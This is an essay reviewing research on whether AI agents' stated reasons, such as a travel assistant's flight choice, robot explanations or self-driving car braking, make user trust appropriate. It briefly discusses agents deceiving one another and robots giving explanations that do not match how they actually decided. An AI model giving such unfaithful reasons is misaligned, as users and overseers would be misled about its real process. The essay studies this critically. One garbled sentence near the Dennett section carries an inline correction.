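# Explaining what an AI agent did: how stated reasons affect users' trust

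## Reasons, causes and trust

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Examples include household robots, self-driving cars, and language models that use software tools to book travel or edit files. Users rarely see how an action came about, and the computation behind it is usually too long or obscure to follow. Developers can instead have the agent state a short reason. Much of the work in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, is based on the expectation that explanations will lead people to trust the system. Researchers often do not distinguish whether explanations have this effect, which is an empirical question, from whether people would be right to trust a system on that basis.

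Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Chicago for a 4:00 p.m. meeting. The user expects the 9:00 a.m. flight, but the assistant books the 11:40. It could send only the confirmation. It could attach a complete log of every search it ran, every fare it found and every score it computed. It could report a mechanism, explaining that the ranking program scored the 11:40 flight at 0.83 and the 9:00 flight at 0.79, and that the software books whichever flight scores highest. Or it could give a reason, explaining that the 9:00 flight has a 35-minute connection in Detroit, the 11:40 is direct, and the user has to be there by 4:00.

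The log holds the most information but is probably the least useful. The scores are a mechanistic explanation, which gives the prior events or processes that produced an action without mentioning a goal. Even if they are accurate, a user who reads them still does not know why the later flight ranked higher. The remark about Detroit is a reason explanation, which gives the goal, belief or preference on which the agent based its choice.

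### How people explain what someone did

The distinction between reasons and mere causes is much older than AI. The psychologist Bertram Malle has developed it into a theory of how people explain behavior in everyday life. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) introduces the distinction with two sentences about a student. In the first, Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and in the second, she was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well. Wanting to do well was Anne's reason for choosing to study, but it merely caused her nervousness, which she didn't choose, and she may not even have noticed the connection.

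Someone who explains Anne's studying in this way assumes that she was aware of her reason and acted on it. Malle and his co-authors call this the assumption of subjectivity. The explanation depends on this assumption, since it would make no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she didn't know he had helped. The explainer also assumes that Anne was rational in the modest sense that she wanted some outcome, believed that a certain action would lead to it, and so formed the intention to act.

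The remark about Detroit has the same structure. The assistant's goal is to get the user to Chicago by four, and with the information that a short connection puts this at risk, it chooses the direct flight. A user who accepts the remark as an explanation has already accepted that the assistant was pursuing a goal and picked a flight that made sense. Miller (2018) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that "reasons imply intentionality, subjectivity, and rationality," and the remark carries those implications whether or not they are true of the software.

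People do not always explain intentional acts by giving reasons. Asked why Kim did not vote, someone might answer that she is lazy, or that her whole family is apolitical. Malle calls these causal-history explanations because they point to what lay behind Kim's reasons. Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote." Knobe and Malle make the same point with Jessie, who punishes her son "because she is a tyrant", though she would be unlikely to see it that way. Such explanations can make a person look less rational and less in control. People also cite enabling factors, which take the intention for granted and explain how the act succeeded. For example, the assistant got the 11:40 because seats were left and it had the user's card details. For unintentional behaviour, people cite plain causes.

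The boundaries are less clear for machines. Miller considers a planning program that picks one action over another because it costs less. He classes this as a causal-history explanation, since always minimising cost is something like the program's personality. It would count as a reason only if saving money were the goal at hand. So when a travel assistant says "because it was cheaper", the user cannot tell from the wording whether it is referring to the user's request or to a habit the developer built in. A similar difficulty arises with purpose explanations, which researchers call teleological and which state what an action was for ("to get you there by four"). When the explanation is about a person, it gives a reason and leaves out the verb "wanted", but people also give purpose explanations of things that have no wants, such as hearts and door handles.

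Miller's main aim was to bring this research to computer scientists, who in his view mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His influential survey of more than 250 publications partly explains why the full log fails. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and a contrastive explanation gives only the difference between the two. Both flights go to Chicago on the right day, so the user only needs to hear about the connection in Detroit. People also pick out one or two causes from many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and adjust what they say to what the listener already believes. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, note that people do not want a robot to recite every goal and rejected action it tracked.

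### Treating a machine as though it had reasons

Saying that booking software has a reason is different from saying that Anne has one. The best-known way to make sense of software having reasons comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone using the physical stance works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone using the design stance assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone using the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player uses the intentional stance when she expects the computer to leave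 a knight alone because it "knows" that taking the knight would lose it a rook.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really is a believer, and *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this is so "whatever its innards". On this view, the assistant's reason should be judged by what it lets the user predict. The user should now expect the assistant to avoid tight connections before other important meetings, and to accept an early flight if it is direct. If it books a 30-minute connection before a job interview next week, the remark about Detroit was no guide to its behaviour, however sensible it sounded.

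Researchers who study language-model agents still argue this way. *Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, defends describing agents as deceiving or trusting one another. It argues that someone who has watched the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better by attributing a goal to the agent. The paper also addresses the serious objection that researchers observe a behaviour, give it a psychological label, and then treat the label as evidence of the mental state. It responds by keeping the vocabulary but making no claim about mental states. It concedes that the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, often leaves unclear whether the model held a particular belief at a given moment.

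A different worry seems to me-free readers of Dennett the more practical one.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

A more practical worry is that a stated reason may lead users to expect more than the agent can do. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that Lee Se-dol, playing Go against the program AlphaGo, could only predict its moves by asking what a rational opponent would do, although nothing inside the program corresponds to wanting or believing. That works well enough for Go. But people expect a lot from someone who intends something, such as finding another route to the bakery if the road is closed. A user who hears that the assistant was protecting the four o'clock meeting may likewise expect it to rebook when the 11:40 is delayed,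 which it may be unable to do.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a booking. A person can easily have one without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a traveller in a hurry may accept a flight from an assistant they distrust. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence about reliance.

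More trust is not always better. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. This is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

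Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Trust that comes from a polished interface is unwarranted even if the system is good, because it would stay the same if the system got worse. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Warranted trust rises and falls with the system's quality, and is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong.

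Lee and See name three bases on which such trust might rest. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as how many past bookings worked out. Process is how it operates and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it. A stated reason adds no information about performance. It gives a little information about process if it is faithful, meaning that it names what really produced the decision, but faithfulness is hard to establish for language models. It gives the most information about purpose, though even this is limited, because an assistant whose maker earned a commission on the 11:40 flight could give the same reason.

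Lee and See report that trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. They cite research on personal relationships, and it is not obvious that the finding applies to software. Less fragile trust also has a drawback, since it may persist after errors that should have ended it.

### Four steps from a reason to warranted trust

The common claim that reasons build trust contains four separate claims:

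1. A stated reason makes an action look intentional and not arbitrary.
2. This makes the agent understandable.
3. Understanding raises trust.
4. The trust so gained is warranted.

An arbitrary action here means one that seems to have no reason behind it, or none that would hold in a similar case. It is hard to test whether reasons make actions look intentional, because people see intentions nearly everywhere. In a 1944 experiment that Miller describes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. An agent's action may likewise look intentional before the agent has explained anything, so researchers need a comparison group that receives no reason.

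Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, count an explanation as successful if the user's resulting picture of the system does not conflict with what the system goes on to do, so feeling that one understands is not enough. They warn that users guess at what an explanation leaves out. In their example, a self-driving car reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because debris covers its camera, then hits an unseen bump and crashes into a wall. A passenger who is told only about the speed may blame a reckless program and never think of the camera.

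The explainability-trust hypothesis holds that understanding a system leads people to trust it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, reports mixed results for this hypothesis, possibly because explanations can reveal faults. If the assistant's reason showed that it had wrongly put the meeting down for Wednesday, the user would understand the assistant better but rightly trust it less. Jacovi and Miller accordingly hold that an explanation creates trust only if the user grasps the system's true reasoning and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning. Some evidence also supports the hypothesis. Lee and See cite studies in which a small, unpredictable fault hurt trust more than a large, constant one, so a reason that made an agent's errors predictable might preserve trust in it.

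To tell whether users' trust is warranted, researchers have to compare trust in better and worse systems, or in right and wrong outputs, because average trust can rise even when it isn't warranted.

### What reasons are supposed to be for

Many researchers think that users will not trust AI unless they are given reasons for what it does. Miller calls a version of this the field's "running hypothesis", and Thellman and de Graaf propose that robots should explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people look for understanding and trust within that framework. The conjecture is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics and trust, found that many papers simply assumed that explainability would "build trust", while the empirical results were unclear and few authors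 asked whether the explanations were reliable. *Contextual Trust* (2023) makes the more basic objection that researchers cannot claim explanations guarantee trust when they have not settled what trust is.

Others prefer to rely on track record. Jacovi and Miller observe that a patient can trust a doctor for citing respectable studies or for a long history of correct diagnoses. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives some theoretical support for relying on the history. It models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge and concludes that explanation can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and shares the listener's interests. More knowledgeable explainers may find it harder to explain. But a track record only helps when the next case resembles the earlier ones, so fifty successful domestic bookings are weak evidence that an agent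 can book a trip that needs two visas.

A more suspicious view is that explanations mostly persuade. Miller lists generating trust among the aims of explanations between people, and Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author was enough to make a research article seem more trustworthy. The title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states its main finding. For the longer version of the AI's reasoning, the experimenters had a model's full trace rewritten as three first-person reasons supporting the final decision, as if the writer were "figuring things out in the moment". The result reads like live deliberation, but it was written after the decision was made. Explanations can also reduce trust, for example by exposing a spurious connection behind a decision. The suspicious view is correct if explanations raise trust in bad agents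 as much as in good ones, but if they raise it only in good ones, they are doing more than persuading.

Finally, some hold that people are entitled to reasons whatever the effect on trust. On this view, a bank whose software refuses a loan owes the applicant an explanation, because the refusal affects the applicant, who may want to dispute it. The view does not depend on reasons raising trust, but evidence that the reasons are unfaithful is a serious objection to it, since nobody can usefully dispute a reason that played no part in the decision. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues also distinguish explaining why a system behaved as it did from justifying the behaviour. A bank could explain its refusal accurately and still have treated the applicant unfairly.

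## Robots: whether people take an action as done for a reason

An action may look intentional before anyone explains it, so it matters how people see a machine that gives no reason. Robots are useful for studying this because experimenters can show one group a person doing something and another group a robot doing the same thing.

### A person and a robot in the same kitchen

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 university students a questionnaire about a character called Ellis. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Each of the eight pages had a photograph of Ellis in a kitchen and a sentence describing the scene. In the four desirable scenes, Ellis mopped the floor, made a fantastic cake, got a tip from the dinner guests, or was happy to be in the kitchen. In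 the four undesirable scenes, Ellis lied about having cooked the dinner, burned the cake, broke a glass, or was frustrated over cooking. The students used seven-point scales to rate how intentional and desirable the behaviour was and how much control Ellis had over it. They also rated the plausibility of seven possible causes, including a conscious goal, a disposition and an uncontrollable event.

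On average, the students rated the robot's behaviour as intentional as the person's (4.16 against 4.14), but thought the person had slightly more control (4.61 against 4.08). They rated most causes about equally plausible for both. The paper reports no significant difference in 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes and eight scenes make only 56.

Nine of the twelve differences concerned goals or dispositions. In five of the eight scenes, students thought a disposition explained the person's behaviour better than the robot's. This may partly reflect the Swedish wording, since the term on the questionnaire can also mean a personality trait, and people may be reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot. Students thought a goal explained the fantastic cake better when the person had baked it, but they thought a goal explained three of the undesirable scenes better for the robot than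 for the person. Goals were rated 2.3 for the robot and 1.4 for the person as an explanation of the burnt cake, and 2.5 and 1.6 for the broken glass.

Thellman and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the robot's undesirable behaviour also looked more intentional than the person's. They report lower ratings for the robot in three of the four undesirable scenes in their results section, but higher ones in their discussion. The discussion must be right, because the two versions of Ellis had equal ratings overall and the person was rated higher in the desirable scenes (5.40 against 5.00). The robot must therefore have been rated higher in the undesirable scenes, at roughly 3.3 against 2.9. The difference across the four undesirable scenes was not statistically significant.

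The researchers suggest that people see robots as more inclined than humans to act undesirably. A more mundane explanation is that people assume a machine does what its makers set it up to do, so nothing it does is quite an accident. Either way, a machine's unexplained mistake may look deliberate. The user then needs to hear a mere cause, such as a failed oven sensor, which would make the behaviour look less intentional. The common claim that reasons build trust by making actions look intentional does not cover such cases.

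The students saw only a photograph and a sentence, and the wording partly determined their answers. Lying is intentional by definition, so a student who read that the robot lied about the dinner had already been told that it acted intentionally. Páez (2020) points out a related weakness of self-reports in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*. Participants may get the idea of mental states from the questions, and a form that asks about a "conscious goal" invites this. The students also disagreed more about the robot than about the person. Because Ellis never gave a reason in any scene, the experiment shows only what people assume before they hear one.

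### What people's own explanations take for granted

Another method is to ask people to explain a robot's action in their own words and examine what their explanations presuppose. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, de Graaf and Malle (2019) applied Malle's theory of how people explain human behavior to explanations of robot behavior. If an onlooker says that a robot watered a plant "because the soil was dry", the explanation doesn't mention a mental state. Under Malle's assumption of subjectivity, however, the onlooker has still credited the robot with something like a belief. Saying "because it thought the soil was dry" would make that belief explicit. People who would never claim that robots have beliefs may still use the shorter form to explain a robot's actions.

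Thellman and de Graaf cite this study and the kitchen experiment as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. But people can do this without thinking that robots have minds. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, compare robots with Donald Duck, whose anger viewers understand without believing that he has mental states. They also cite research in which people described a robot's behaviour as though it had a mind, then denied that it had one. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, explains that, for Dennett, two people who attribute the same beliefs to a robot should make the same predictions even if only one of them thinks the beliefs are real.

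Some evidence suggests that people do not attribute mental states to robots. Given a choice between saying that a robot "knew" where a box was and that it "identified" the location, people preferred "identified", which does not imply a mental state. Páez describes a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with inferring others' mental states did not respond to artificial agents, however human they looked. In another study, people's brains reacted differently during rock-paper-scissors depending on whether they believed their opponent was a human or a machine. Páez calls the evidence on both sides "unimpressive", and he is right that much of it depends on how researchers put the question.

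### How a robot's looks change the expected explanation

If people treat robots as acting for reasons, they should also expect robots to give reasons. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested this with 180 people in the UK. The researchers showed each person a picture of one of three robots and introduced it as an autonomous household helper. In a database that rates robots out of 100 for how human they look, Toyota's one-armed Human Support Robot scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which could pass for a woman in a photograph, scores 97. Participants read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each, producing 1,800 explanations in total.

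Most of the explanations referred to a mental capacity such as perceiving, knowing or wanting: 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between mental explanations and human-like appearance was statistically significant but weak (0.18), and the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. Appearance therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, since people gave mostly mental explanations even for the Toyota robot, which has one arm and a gripper. Kopecka and Such think this may be because they described all three robots as autonomous.

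The percentages also depend on generous coding. Kopecka and Such counted "To keep the plant healthy" as attributing a desire and "The fridge was empty" as attributing perception. The first explanation gives a purpose, and it would apply equally well to a garden sprinkler, which has no desires. Almost no one expected the robots to cite feelings.

The remaining explanations mostly mentioned programming, instructions from the user, routines or sensors. Participants mentioned sensors and scanning more for the Toyota robot than for the other two. The more human the robot looked, the less often participants expected it to say that the user had told it to act. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to treat a human-looking robot as a tool, or may find it so eerie that they don't want to talk to it.

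Only two of the 1,800 explanations named an alternative the robot had passed over. In one, the robot hung up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer, to save money. This is surprising given Miller's argument that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, though the contrast may have been too obvious to write down. The study recorded what people expect to hear, which may differ from what they would find useful.

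### Whether an unexplained action looks arbitrary

People can see an action as both intentional and arbitrary. Someone who picks lottery numbers at random picks them on purpose, but has no reason for choosing those numbers and would probably pick others next week. So even if every participant in the kitchen experiment had given the robot the top rating for intentionality, they might still have thought that it mopped the floor for no particular reason.

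Few experiments directly measure whether people think a robot acted for a reason. In a direct test, the experimenter would show people an odd action, such as a robot putting a clean plate back in the dishwasher, and give only some of them a reason for it. The experimenter would then ask everyone whether the robot had a reason, had malfunctioned or had acted at random. Such tests are scarce even though researchers have often studied how people see robots' minds. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, reviews 155 empirical studies of that subject.

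The nearest substitute is "an uncontrollable event", one of the causes students rated in the kitchen experiment. They gave it an average plausibility of 3.9 when the robot broke the glass and 4.6 when the person did. For the burnt cake, the ratings were 3.5 and 4.1. These ratings don't support the idea that people dismiss a robot's mishaps as things that just happened to it, but a student who blamed faulty software might not have called that an uncontrollable event. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) instead distinguished robots that seem unable to do a task from robots that seem not to try, but neither description treats the failure as random.

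Indirect evidence also suggests that people look for reasons when an action puzzles them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) cites research in which people expected explanations after errors or unexpected behaviour, but not after routine success. Miller describes experiments on human behaviour in which people judged that an action and its explanation did not make sense when the beliefs, desires and intentions behind the action were inconsistent. Giving a bad reason might therefore make an action look more arbitrary than giving none. If the travel assistant had said that it chose the 11:40 flight to save money, when that flight was the more expensive one, the user would have had more cause to suspect a malfunction than if it had just sent the confirmation.

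### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did vary the explanation. The researchers built a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. This task is difficult to learn from video because a camera does not show how hard a hand is pressing, so people demonstrated it 64 times on three bottles while wearing a glove with force sensors. The researchers then trained two models on the recordings.

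The first model is a planner, which treats actions such as push, twist and pull as words, and learns from the demonstrations which sequences form a valid sentence. The other is a force model, which converts the forces on the robot's gripper into the equivalent state of a human hand and predicts what the demonstrator would have done next. A third program combines them by choosing the next action *a*ₜ₊₁ that maximises

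*p*(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *a*₀:ₜ, *f*ₜ, *G*),

where *a*₀:ₜ is the sequence of actions so far, *f*ₜ is the current force reading and *G* is the grammar. The robot opened bottles more often with the combined program than with either model alone.

For the trust experiment, the researchers divided 150 students into five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw nothing else. Three groups saw a live display beside the video, showing the robot's plan, the forces on its gripper, or both. The last group read a short summary at the end of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote these summaries themselves, based on the robot's plan. In the published example, the key actions are three pushes and three twists of the cap.

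The students then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Afterwards they watched a new, successful run without any explanation. The video paused after each action, and they had to choose the robot's next action from eight options, so pure guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
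|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64% |
| Plan only | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces only | 75.7 | 54% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

Students who saw the plan, with or without the forces, trusted the robot about ten points more than those who saw no explanation or read the summary. The force display on its own made no significant difference. The trust results are not very secure, because their p-values are between 0.019 and 0.030 and five groups allow ten comparisons. The prediction results for the two groups that saw the plan are more secure, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004.

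Correct prediction is better seen as a measure of understanding than of trust, since a person can confidently predict that a robot will fail. Edmonds and colleagues use it as a second measure of trust, arguing that people trust what they can predict. If it measures understanding instead, the summary group is the most informative of the five. That group predicted the robot's behavior significantly better than students who received no explanation, and not significantly worse than those who saw the plan, but trusted the robot no more than the students who received no explanation. This is evidence against the claim that understanding a robot produces trust in it.

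The result counts against brief recaps, but it doesn't show that short explanations in general fail to earn trust, because no group was given a reason for the robot's actions. "Three pushes and three twists" describes what the robot did. A reason would be that the robot pushed the cap down because it was trying to release the lock, and the lock opens only under pressure. The summary also differed from the plan display in ways other than length. It was text, it came after the robot had finished, and it described the run as a whole, while the display followed each action.

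The researchers suspect that the plan display worked because it gave students "a sense that the robot actively makes rational decisions", while the display of forces was too tedious to do so. If they are right, this is some evidence that people trust a robot more when it seems rational. But they did not ask the students whether the robot seemed rational. Páez expects such displays to have the opposite effect, because laying out a robot's software makes it harder to think of the robot as having a human-like mind.

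The experiment also cannot show that the extra trust was warranted. Every group saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the additional ten points came from the display. Jacovi and Miller's test would require a better or worse robot for comparison. On the bottle with the most complex lock, which has to be pinched, the force model alone did better than the planner alone. The planner's display, which raised trust most on its own, therefore left out information that the robot needed for the hardest case. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge this divergence and advise engineers to combine components that gain trust with components that perform well. A sceptic might object that this amounts to adding a persuasive display to a good robot, and that one could also be added to a bad robot.

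The effect may not last, either. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that the effect of an explanation faded over repeated trials, until people who had received one trusted the robot no more than people who had not. Participants' survey answers also did not reflect changes in trust detected by a dual-task measure. So a single rating after two videos is weak evidence of how people would treat a robot they lived with.

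### Reading a mind into a robot

If reasons lead people to see a mind behind a robot's actions, they may also lead people to misjudge what the robot will do. In an experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of someone trying to deceive Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper looked away. Only 19% of the viewers explained Pepper's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. Robots arguably have no beliefs about other people's intentions, so these viewers credited Pepper with an ability it lacked. They were also less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task, which suggests that the mistake affected how they dealt with it.

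People also make simpler mistakes about what a robot can perceive. Robots perceive the world differently from humans, and people may not readily understand how, which Thellman and de Graaf call the perceptual belief problem. Suppose a robot explains that it stopped clearing up because the table was empty. A person would normally assume it had looked at the whole table, but its camera might have covered only half. The reason would be accurate about what the robot had registered but would still mislead the listener.

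Páez objects that features which make a robot easier to understand as having a mind tend to hide how it really decides. Some developers have robots explain an action as a human who had done the same thing might, without claiming to describe the robot's internal process. Páez says these explanations are, strictly speaking, false, and that the developers have in a sense built "lying robots". His objection depends on how the robot is used. Someone who keeps a robot for company may not care how it arrives at its remarks, but a user in law, finance or medicine will want reasons that match the underlying process.

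It is also unclear whether people trust a robot much more when they attribute mental states to it. Páez cites a meta-analysis in which the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, influenced trust the most. Human factors had little influence, although the analysis included few studies of them.

Defenders of reason explanations reply that people will attribute mental states to machines whatever developers do. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations should therefore keep the user's picture of the system coherent, whether or not the attributions are philosophically correct. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, considers such attributions ethical as long as it is obvious that the agent is artificial, and wants explanations to help users find the right way to interpret it in each situation. Kopecka and Such suggest that very human-looking robots might give less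 human-sounding explanations where people are likely to overestimate them. These proposals are sensible, but a coherent picture is useful only if it also helps people predict what the robot will do.

It is largely unknown whether the intentional stance, which explains behavior by beliefs and desires, helps people predict what robots will do. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that researchers had mostly not assessed this, despite ample evidence that people adopt the stance towards robots. Studies often confused the question with others, such as whether robots have minds or whether people think they do. The stance is probably more useful for some robots than for others. Saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer adds nothing if you know how it works, but someone playing against a chess program has few other ways to predict its moves. Páez also objects that the stance assumes rationality,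 while systems based on deep learning may behave irrationally and inherit their trainers' biases.

Thellman and Ziemke propose testing this with the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to find out whether children understand what others believe. In the scene with the two cups, if the ball had stayed under the blue cup, a viewer could predict where Pepper would look just by knowing where the ball was. Once the person has moved the ball, a viewer who expects Pepper to look under the blue cup must be relying on what Pepper believes. Comparing such predictions with what the robot then does would show whether attributing beliefs to it helps people predict its actions. Viewers in the bottle experiment did predict a robot's next action, but they could have done so just by remembering that a twist follows a push, so the experiment cannot be used to test this.

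## A self-driving car that says why it braked

The students who watched the bottle-opening robot were not told the purpose of its actions. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, compared explanations with and without a stated purpose. They chose driving partly because most people understand it well enough to judge.

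In the first of two studies, 54 people in the United States watched short animations of traffic from above, each with one blue car. In one of the 14 scenes, the blue car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck. The car brakes sharply as a child emerges. Each participant saw seven scenes, learned where the blue car was heading, and answered four questions about the car in their own words. The questions called it a "self-driving car" for half the participants and simply a "car" for the other half.

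### Four ways to explain the braking

Each question aimed at a different kind of explanation. The sentences about the ball in this table are illustrations, not answers from the study.

| Kind | Example from the paper | The ball |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The car stopped because it ground to a halt. | The car braked hard beside a parked truck. |
| Mechanistic | The car stopped because it ran out of gas. | The car braked because a ball rolled in front of it. |
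| Purpose | Mary opened the fridge in order to get some milk. | The car braked to avoid hitting a child who might be following the ball. |
| Counterfactual | If the pedestrians were not crossing, the car would not have stopped. | If the ball had not rolled out, the car would not have braked. |

The description explains nothing, but the researchers included it because people often offer descriptions when someone asks them for an explanation.

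The counterfactual about the pedestrians gives the event that the stop depended on but not the stop's purpose. It would be equally true of a car that stops to protect people, one that stops to avoid damage to itself, and one that stops whenever its sensors register movement. A counterfactual can convey the purpose if it changes the car's action instead of the cause, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians". This states the bad outcome that the stop prevented, which an agent that compares the outcomes of its options could work out from its own goals. Gyevnar and colleagues asked for the form that changes the cause, which they write as "if not C, then not E", where C is the cause and E the effect.

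The omission matters more with the ball, because hitting a ball does little harm. A passenger told only that the car would not have braked without the ball may conclude that it mistakes toys for serious obstacles. If the explanation mentions the child, the passenger can also predict that the car will creep past the truck after the ball has gone.

### What the raters preferred

For the second study, the researchers left out the descriptions and had 382 new people rate the other 986 explanations. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single quality score.

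The researchers first predicted that answers to the purpose question would score higher than answers to the counterfactual question. They did, but only by an estimated 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Mechanistic answers had an advantage of 0.10. The results therefore give no sign that people prefer purposes to mechanisms when judging these answers, although the paper recommends giving purpose explanations priority. Quality varied far more within each kind of answer than between kinds. In a scene where the car stops at a crossing, one answer to the purpose question, about obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe, scored 4.8, while another, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06.

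Even the small disadvantage of counterfactuals may come from the wording of the question. People had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, but the raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car acted as it did. Gyevnar and colleagues checked whether people had put less effort into the counterfactuals. These were the longest answers, and the disadvantage remained when the analysis took length into account, but that check does not address the mismatch between what people were asked and what the raters judged.

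Earlier research had favoured counterfactual explanations. In an experiment by Celar and Byrne, people saw a program decide whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. They were more satisfied with a counterfactual explanation (the driver would have been under the limit after three units) than with a causal one (five units had put the driver over it). Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals work well for simple rules like this one, but that people treat a car in traffic as an agent with goals because it is more complex. This is plausible, but their study did not include a simple program for comparison.

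The evidence is stronger for the second prediction, that explanations would seem better the more they appeared to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Perceived purpose predicted quality better than references to other road users, the road layout or traffic laws did, even among answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual questions. Those answers could also refer to purpose because people mixed kinds of explanation, and 73% of the explanations contained at least two.

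The correlation between perceived purpose and satisfaction is still modest, at 0.31. The same people rated both, so someone who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on both. The researchers also told the writers, but not the raters, where the car was going. An explanation that mentioned the destination therefore gave raters information that a real passenger would usually already have.

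Perceived purpose was also the best predictor of the trust rating, with a correlation of 0.27. For this rating, people reported whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to. This is close to a measure of warranted trust, but it records only whether people felt able to judge. The rating barely depended on which kind of question the explanation's writer had answered. Purpose and mechanistic answers each had an advantage of 0.04 over counterfactual ones, and the confidence interval for the purpose advantage included zero.

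The third prediction was that people would be less satisfied with explanations of a self-driving car than with explanations of a human driver, given the same amount of perceived purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues found no such difference, and their analysis favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1. However, only the people who wrote the explanations had read different versions. The raters' questions always called the vehicle a self-driving car, so the result mainly shows that people write about a self-driving car's purposes as readily and as well as they write about an ordinary car's. This agrees with the students' ratings of Ellis in the kitchen experiment.

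The 382 raters watched an animation and judged explanations that other people had written about it. They were not relying on a car, could not take control of one and had nothing at risk, so the study does not measure trust as Lee and See define it. The explanations also could not be faithful, because the researchers had animated the blue car and it made no decisions to report. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that a satisfying explanation may not help anyone predict what a car will do. They also warn that after an accident, a company could use purpose explanations to describe the car as though a person had been driving, which would draw attention away from its designers.

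### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

In an older experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students steered, but the car braked by itself when, for example, a pedestrian stepped into the road. Before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both in one sentence. The fourth group heard nothing.

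Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running off the edge of the road 2.8 times on average. Those who also heard why drove most safely, running off 1.1 times. Among students who weren't told what the car was doing, hearing why made no difference to their driving. Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged students to leave everything to the car, including the steering, though they did not measure this. The result also calls for some caution because the researchers recorded six aspects of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on running off the road.

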